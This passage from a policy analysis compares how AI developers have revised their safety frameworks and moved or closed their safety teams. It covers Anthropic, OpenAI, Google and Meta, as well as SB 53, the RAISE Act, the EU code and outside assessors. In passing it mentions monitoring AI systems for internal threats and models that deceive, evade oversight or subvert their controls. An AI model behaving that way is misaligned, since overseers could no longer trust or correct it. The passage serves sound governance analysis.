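- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- a state it calls "eyes on everything", with logs of all critical AI development work and AI systems that search them for threats from staff or from other AI systems;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to trick the tests themselves;
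- an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined; and
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a narrower version of the goal for defeating safeguards, covering chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months early.

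The policy's recommendations for the industry go much further. At this threshold, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic excluded much the same insider threat from ASL-3 in May 2025. The company now includes it in the standard it recommends for all developers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

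Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a pause. It is harder to judge whether the appendix required one, because its rules apply to "highly capable" models and Anthropic had not said which model, if any, now qualified. The rules also depend on evidence about competitors. At the time, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its second-highest level for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed clear evidence that no competitor was close.

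The company said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Its last risk report came out in August, and the policy allows up to six months between reports, so the next might not appear until February 2027. If a new internal model posed significantly greater risks, the company would have to produce an analysis within 30 days.

### Should a safety promise be revisable?

Anthropic defends its frequent revisions by saying how little anyone knew at the start. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an attempt to address risks "that are not present at the time the policy is written". Some of its early guesses were poor. Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, and the company came to think that a model did not need ASL-3 safeguards at the level of self-copying ability it had first set. Keeping such rules would take up testers' time with the wrong work.

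In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone while its competitors raced ahead, the old text misled people. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

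The counterargument is that a promise is useful to outsiders only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now disregard any AI developer's safety promises. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

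How to judge a withdrawn promise depends heavily on what the company learned after making it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after learning that its tests could not measure such a buffer. By the time it dropped the unconditional pause, it had learned mainly that competition was fierce and regulation weak. It could have foreseen both in 2023, and to some extent it did, since the original text included a warning about competitors. A developer loses little by pausing when no competitor is close, so the promise would have mattered when competition was fierce.

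Anthropic's best answer is that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe as well as cost the company money. That may be true, but Anthropic would judge this itself, with a great deal of money at stake.

Anthropic could remain free to revise its policy and still give outsiders more to rely on if it applied each amendment only to models whose testing had not yet begun. Under that rule, it could have corrected the insider footnote in May 2025, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard. Clinical trials allow changes on a similar principle.

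Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as voluntary. This counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing inconvenient, but the company set the delay's length and scope and could change either without amending the policy.

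## Teams split up and frameworks revised at Microsoft, Meta and Google

Microsoft, Meta and Google have also broken up or moved teams that worked on AI risks, and Meta and Google have rewritten their safety frameworks. Most of the teams dealt with product ethics, meaning harms such as biased results or the imitation of living artists, and did not test models for severe risks such as help with weapons. The framework revisions are closer to what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, because Meta and Google each weakened or removed an explicit instruction to stop work on a dangerous model.

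### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 employees, including philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people. On 6 March 2023 it told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 employees at the time.

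John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the October cut at a staff meeting. He said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He assured staff that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work moving into the product teams. Five months later he told the team it was closing.

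Microsoft dismissed the last members of Ethics and Society, a central team that worked out what the company's AI rules meant for a given product. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes those rules. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues often read the office's principles and did not know how to apply them, and that Ethics and Society existed to show them how. In its public statement, Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people in its product teams and in the office who were accountable for its principles.

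The team could advise but apparently could not stop a launch. In 2022 its researchers tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. They suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool beforehand to address the team's concerns.

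Nearly everything known about the closure comes from this one report. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) also relies on it. Platformer's report is strong, though, because it drew on a recording of the October meeting and a statement from Microsoft thanking the team for its past work.

Microsoft had not yet published any rules about severe risks when it closed the team, so the closure did not change any. It has since written a Frontier Governance Framework, one of twelve such policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

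### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems in its AI systems, such as training data that was not diverse enough. According to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*, Meta broke up the team a year after closing a separate responsible innovation group.

On 18 November 2023 the news site The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest would move to its AI infrastructure division. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the team's members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

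Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, but the staff kept their jobs. It is less clear what happened to their duties, because "support" for other teams' efforts makes nobody specifically responsible for finding problems. The evidence again comes from one report, which other outlets repeated. The Hindu's *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* noted that Meta had not immediately answered Reuters' questions. However, Verdict reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the transfers to The Information, so the basic facts are not in doubt.

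### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed the company's projects against its AI Principles, a public list of commitments. The team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to a summary by Best of AI. Because its job was to examine particular projects, it was more like a staff advisory group than Microsoft's or Meta's team was.

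In January 2024 *Wired* reported that Google was splitting the team. About 90% of its members would move to the company's trust and safety staff, according to BTW Media's account of the report, and 10% would stay, leaving roughly three people. Jen Gennai, the team's founder and head, was leaving her post, as was Sara Tangdall, another influential member.

*Wired* relied on four people familiar with the changes. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google gave some support for that claim in April in *Building for our AI future*, writing that it had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into trust and safety and was investing more in testing there. It did not name Responsible Innovation or explain who would now do the 500 reviews a year.

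### The team that Google moved out of DeepMind

In the same April 2024 post, Google said it was moving its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, it decided to move a responsibility team out of Google DeepMind.

About 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility unit were to join global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the move after reviewing the internal email that announced it.

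This is the most important of the three companies' team changes, because the unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that staff told managers the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of the work of the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes similar fears about access.

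The complaint about independence is debatable. Moving testers away from the lab frees them from managers who want to launch the model, much as the FDA prefers a trial's reporting statistician to be independent of the sponsor. But the head of a lobbying department has a different reason to dislike a bad result, because it could make it harder to argue against new regulation. Distance also has a practical drawback if testers see fewer early versions of a model. OpenAI had moved its safety staff closer to its researchers weeks earlier, and people worried about independence then too.

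DeepMind had just lost some autonomy. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes to the lab's leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, and nobody else received the title. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was gradually absorbing the lab, while a spokesperson said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

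### What counts as a disbanded safety team

| Team | Subject | What the company did | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Product ethics | Cut it in 2022, closed it in 2023 | Platformer, with a recording and a company statement |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Product ethics | Split it up in 2023 | The Information, with confirmation from Meta |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Product ethics | Moved about 90% of it in 2024 | *Wired*, from four unnamed people |
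| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | Both | Moved it to global affairs in 2026 | *Wall Street Journal*, from an internal email |

A count of "disbanded safety teams" could add all four teams to OpenAI's closures. Only the DeepMind unit assessed severe risks, however, and Google changed its reporting line without breaking it up. There is no good evidence that Microsoft, Meta or Google has disbanded a team that assessed severe risks.

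The product ethics cases are still useful evidence of how little protection such teams have. Montgomery's assurance that his team would survive lasted five months, and he didn't need anyone outside Microsoft to agree before he reversed it. But the closures are weak evidence of how these companies would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon, and their safety frameworks are a better guide to that.

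### Meta's new framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, after signing a set of international safety commitments in May 2024. On 8 April 2026, it announced a replacement in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta presents the replacement, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, as a second edition of the old framework under a new name.

Both documents are based on "threat scenarios", plausible routes to a catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills producing a known chemical weapon. The main differences from the earlier one, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, are as follows.

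| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| High threshold | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario but does not enable it | Releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Response to High | Do not release | Release only with safeguards that lower the risk to moderate |
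| Critical threshold | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot prevent this in the planned release | The same, or further development could itself contribute substantially to a threat scenario |
| Response to Critical | Stop development | Develop only if the risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Who decides on release | An unspecified leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

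Meta tightened its framework by making the Critical threshold easier to reach, but it also loosened the response. The response may have loosened less than it appears to have in the table. Elsewhere in the 2026 text, Meta promises to continue developing a Critical model only after safeguards have lowered the risk to moderate, and acknowledges that the necessary security is incompatible with active development. Under that passage, work would have to pause. The phrase "within acceptable levels" is vaguer, and a manager who wanted to continue would presumably rely on it.

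The new text is clearer about who is in charge. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had reported that it was unclear who belonged to the leadership team. The new text names two posts, but its rules for them are not quite consistent. One passage lets either official approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

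This matters little in practice, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer. Alexandr Wang took that title in 2025, when he joined Meta to lead the lab that builds its most advanced models. The person who makes the final decision about a model's risks would therefore also be responsible for producing it. Meta's board oversees the company's overall compliance, but the framework does not give it a vote on each release.

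Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The director is responsible for updates, and the accountability section does not require the board or anyone outside the company to approve them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta announced the framework on the day it launched Muse Spark, a model it said it had evaluated under the updated rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the test results influenced the wording of the rules, though staff may well have finished the thresholds before testing the model.

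The 2026 version also added a requirement for Meta to publish a "preparedness report" on each major release, with its test results and its reasons for going ahead, and to explain any redactions as far as it safely can. Meta is also developing a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, although those reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the director as well as the company's internal governance staff.

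### Google DeepMind's two councils

DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. It has written on its website that the first council checks research and projects against Google's AI Principles and is co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems. Google does not appear to have published a charter or a full list of members for either council.

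Both councils had a formal role for less than eight months. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), staff had to write a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The plan would be reviewed and approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the two councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically whether the company was following the framework. Approving plans is a stronger power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, since that group only makes recommendations. However, the framework named the councils only as examples, so Google could choose which body to ask.

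Version 3.0 removed all three names and gave the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Two months later, the Future of Life Institute still relied on version 2.0 to describe how Google made these decisions. Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance, but it does not name any body.

The councils may be working as before, but Google could also have merged them, replaced their members or closed them without changing the framework. OpenAI gained the same freedom when it left its Preparedness team out of its framework.

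### Four versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has revised the framework that contains them three times.

| Version | Main additions | Main losses | Promise about revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | None | Periodic review |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Deceptive AI; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; the councils' role | Autonomy; fixed intervals between tests; the firm commitment to act if safeguards are late | Publication of substantive revisions "as appropriate" |
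| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | The councils' names; the mention of a hold | An update at least once a year |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" thresholds for some risks; stronger security | The promise of a yearly update | A review at least once a year |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) said that if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further release or development, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing a threshold unprotected. Version 2.0 weakened the wording, saying that the response "may involve" a hold. The sentence does not appear in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025).

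Google's framework still implies part of the hold. Google still cannot release a model that passes a threshold until its governance function accepts the safeguards, and it cannot develop the model further without adequate security. But Google can judge security adequate if it matches what other developers use for similar models. It may also treat a release as adding little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. OpenAI allows itself a similar exception but must publicly acknowledge using it, which Google's framework does not require.

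The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has also changed. Version 1.0 gave the example of a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the overall pace of AI progress, which Cotra estimates is roughly equivalent. Version 3.0 dropped the number and requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating".

Google made another change to the same sentence. In version 2.0, a model met the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, but version 3.0 counts only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of Google's research but had not yet been given to its researchers would meet the old threshold but not the new one. Google could reasonably argue that measured progress is better evidence than a guess about what a model could do, and that its early warnings should come before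 a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic instead counts the acceleration it expects.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) makes those early warnings easier to adjust. Google sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each critical level, so that staff have time to prepare. Suppose a score of 60 on a biological weapons test triggers the alert, and a new model scores 65. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include "updating the alert threshold", presumably upward. If Google raised the threshold to 75, a later model that scored 70 would not trigger the alert.

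This may be the right response to an alert that was set too low, and the critical level does not change. But it lets the company loosen a limit after seeing a result that crossed it, which is what a trial charter is meant to prevent. The framework does not require Google to publish either number. Version 3.0 suggested adding more tests in the same situation.

Version 3.1 also made the framework stricter in several ways. The tracked thresholds require Google to assess and reduce some risks before they become severe, including the risk of a model that can evade basic oversight. For models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google now recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders the year before. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, identifies the tracked thresholds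 and the security recommendation as the main changes.

Google has publicised its additions much more than its deletions. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) emphasised stronger security in version 2.0. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, called version 3.0 the company's most comprehensive approach yet and did not mention that the framework no longer named the councils or included the hold. The change log in version 3.1 lists six improvements in that version but gives only dates for earlier versions. Readers have to compare the full texts to find what Google removed, whereas Anthropic publishes marked-up copies for many of its revisions.

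Since version 3.0 of the framework, "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review each update but need not approve it. Google has not identified those bodies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two councils reviewed the version that removed their names.

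## Laws and agreements that limit changes to safety bodies and frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish and explain material changes to their safety frameworks. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both states let a change take effect before the developer publishes it. The European Union's code of practice is stricter because every version of a framework has to meet its standard, but companies can choose not to sign it. Neither the state laws nor the code forbids a developer from disbanding a safety team. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary.

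### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53*, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the act, catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

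The words "comply with" matter most, because a developer that breaks its own framework now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For companies under these duties, $1 million is a small sum, less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest.

California's act requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance, but the company decides what to promise. It sets the thresholds itself and can change them later. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the act does not define the term. Deleting a threshold would surely count, but a developer might plausibly decide that a change like Anthropic's May 2025 amendment to its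 insider footnote, which the company called minor, does not.

California's act doesn't require the justification to be good. It penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could write that it dropped a rule because its competitors had none, and if that was true, it would have met the requirement to justify the change.

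A developer that would commit a violation by ignoring an inconvenient rule can avoid it by removing the rule first and publishing the change on time. There is a case for allowing this, because a law that prevented changes to frameworks would also have preserved their mistakes, such as the safety buffer that Anthropic found it could not measure. Companies would probably also have promised less to begin with.

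It can also be unclear which document the act covers. OpenAI's instruction to halt work on a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote with this law in mind. If the act covers only the Frontier Governance Framework, California cannot penalise OpenAI for not following that instruction or for changing it without disclosing the change. However, the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework also fits that description, so a court might have to decide whether the act covers it.

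### Whether SB 53 covers a dissolved team

SB 53 regulates safety teams only indirectly, by requiring a company's framework to describe its "internal governance practices". Its effect on a team therefore depends on what the company has written there. If a framework requires a named biology team to report on every model before launch, the company could not dissolve that team and keep launching models without either breaking or amending the framework, and it would have to publish any material amendment within 30 days.

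A framework that mentions only an "appropriate governance function", like Google's, gives a team no such protection. Because a company can't violate details it never specified, the act even gives developers a reason to keep the wording general.

The act's whistleblower protections may help safety teams more than its rules on frameworks do. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

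Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A tester could use the channel to tell the board that nobody had taken over a closed team's work. But the tester would have to connect the closure to a catastrophic risk or a violation, because closing a team is not in itself either one.

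An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, which might have found such gaps even if no employee reported them. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists removing the audit requirement among several changes made to address opposition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the December text with one much closer to California's.

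As in California, a developer has 30 days to publish a material modification to its framework and the justification for it, and doesn't need anyone's approval. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also $1 million, but it rises to $3 million for later ones.

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A phrase such as "appropriate governance function" may not be enough in New York. If companies have to name the people or committees that make decisions, replacing them could count as a material modification, and the public would learn of it within a month.

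The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The act gives the example of requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The power looks broad enough to make developers report closing a team that tests their models, though the act doesn't mention this. By default, New York and California both require a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule in California by writing to the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

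From January, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Losing an entire safety team would therefore not require a new filing, though a change of contact person might.

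Congress could weaken both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Wiley notes that New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can meet these duties by following the code or show compliance by other means. The code's chapter on severe risks, which the institute reproduces as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each company that signs the code to have a safety framework.

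Unlike the American laws, the code sets a standard for the framework's content. The framework must be "state-of-the-art" and remain so whenever the company updates it. It must also define and justify tiers of risk, which work like capability thresholds, and describe in general terms which safeguards the company will need once a model reaches each tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no such description of safeguards for Critical models when Astra reached that level. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

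A signatory can still remove a tier, but the remaining framework must be state of the art. In principle, this requirement blocks some changes that California would allow if the company published them. It may not prevent a change if several leading developers drop the same precaution, because each could then argue that the state of the art had changed.

The code also sets a deadline similar to the one for a trial charter, requiring a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It is less clear whether this deadline applies to later amendments, because it appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the company itself describes how it will confirm updates. Every update needs a version number, a date and a change log explaining how and why the text changed. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises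 these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

The code comes closer than the other texts to protecting the work of a safety team. A signatory's framework must say who is responsible for assessing and reducing severe risks, and the company must give those people adequate resources. METR (2025) has a heading for this in its template framework based on the code. The resources include computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had complained it lacked. A company may still dissolve a team, but it must then give the team's duties to someone else with the means to carry them out.

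Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act. Departing from the code does not automatically break it, so a company that did so could argue that it had met its duties in another way.

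The AI Office also needs enough experts to read a change log and recognise when a change weakens a rule. When the Commission published the final code in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also thought legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and asked for a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers.

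### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. The companies accepted four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

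According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before a common standard exists, with only each company's own rules to audit against.

The voluntary accord sets a deadline for forming a team but doesn't say how long a company must keep it. A company that set up its team in December and dissolved it in March would have met the deadline, and the accord gives nobody the power to reverse the closure. Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine how long the auditor stays. A company might hesitate to offend an administration to which it had made public promises, but that depends on whether the administration notices and cares.

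The January standards could fix some of this, for example by requiring notice before a company closes its team or replaces its auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. California's law may already give it a little legal force, because a developer that closed its team but kept telling the public that the team was managing catastrophic risk could be making the kind of misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits.

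### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited than Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, which Altman had promised on 12 September to match, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It gives METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access for particular studies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had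 chosen credible assessors without being forced to choose any.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each participant and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

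Transluce controls what its report says, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Publication may also be delayed, because OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

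If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company and can then go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This gives the committee a source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's managers.

Transluce does not state who could end its pilot at OpenAI early, and it is also unclear who could end METR's access to Anthropic. The question may not arise at OpenAI, because the pilot is due to end in mid-January anyway. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A company that disliked an assessor's findings could offer worse terms the next time, whereas a trial's monitoring committee normally serves until the trial ends.

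These agreements cover models and don't restrict how either company organises its safety staff. An on-site assessor might still notice that the team behind a particular test no longer exists. Transluce could report this to the committee, but if OpenAI had not announced the reorganisation, it would be non-public information, and OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove it from the published report.

### A threshold dropped a week before a release

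Suppose a developer's framework prohibits the release of any model that scores above 50% on a biological weapons test until the company adds stronger safeguards. In February 2027 its newest model scores 58%. On 8 March the chief executive approves an amendment that deletes the threshold, and on 15 March the company releases the model in the United States and Europe without the extra safeguards. The company has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and it has an outside assessor on terms like Transluce's.

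| Instrument | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a report on the model that summarises its risk assessments and their results | 15 March |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish the amended framework and a justification | 7 April |
| EU code | Give the AI Office the amended framework, with a change log | 15 March |
| EU code, on a strict reading | Wait two weeks after confirming the amendment before releasing the model in Europe | 22 March at the earliest |
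| White House accord | Nothing specific to thresholds, unless the January standards add it | None |
| Assessor agreement | Let the assessor take concerns to the board's safety committee | None |

In the United States, the public could learn of the deletion 23 days after the release. A reader might suspect it sooner by comparing the report due on 15 March, which should summarise the February test, with the old framework, if that is still on the company's website. Under the old framework, a score of 58% should have prevented the release.

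That mismatch also gives California's attorney general the best grounds for a case, because the attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published. The release would then have broken the old rule, which was still the only public one on 15 March. The company would reply that a change can take effect before it is published, because the act allows 30 days to publish it. The act does not settle the point. If the attorney general won, the penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million, and the model would stay on sale. New York could bring the same case under its own act.

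The Commission could go further by asking the company why a framework without the threshold was still state of the art and whether the model's risk was acceptable, and it could have the model recalled if the answers were unsatisfactory. But unless the two-week deadline applies to amendments, the AI Office might not receive the amendment until the day of release, and any action would probably come after Europeans had started using the model.

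The assessor might be the first outside the company to know about the deletion. But the model is internal-only until 15 March, so the assessor cannot publish any results about it before then. The assessor could warn the board's committee, which at OpenAI could halt the release under the conditions set by the attorneys general. Another company might have no one with that power for the assessor to warn.

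A drug company that wanted to remove a safety rule from a trial's protocol would normally need an ethics board's approval first. This developer would have to wait only under the strict reading of the EU code, and only for one more week in Europe. It could avoid that delay by approving the amendment on 1 March, when it would already have known the February score.
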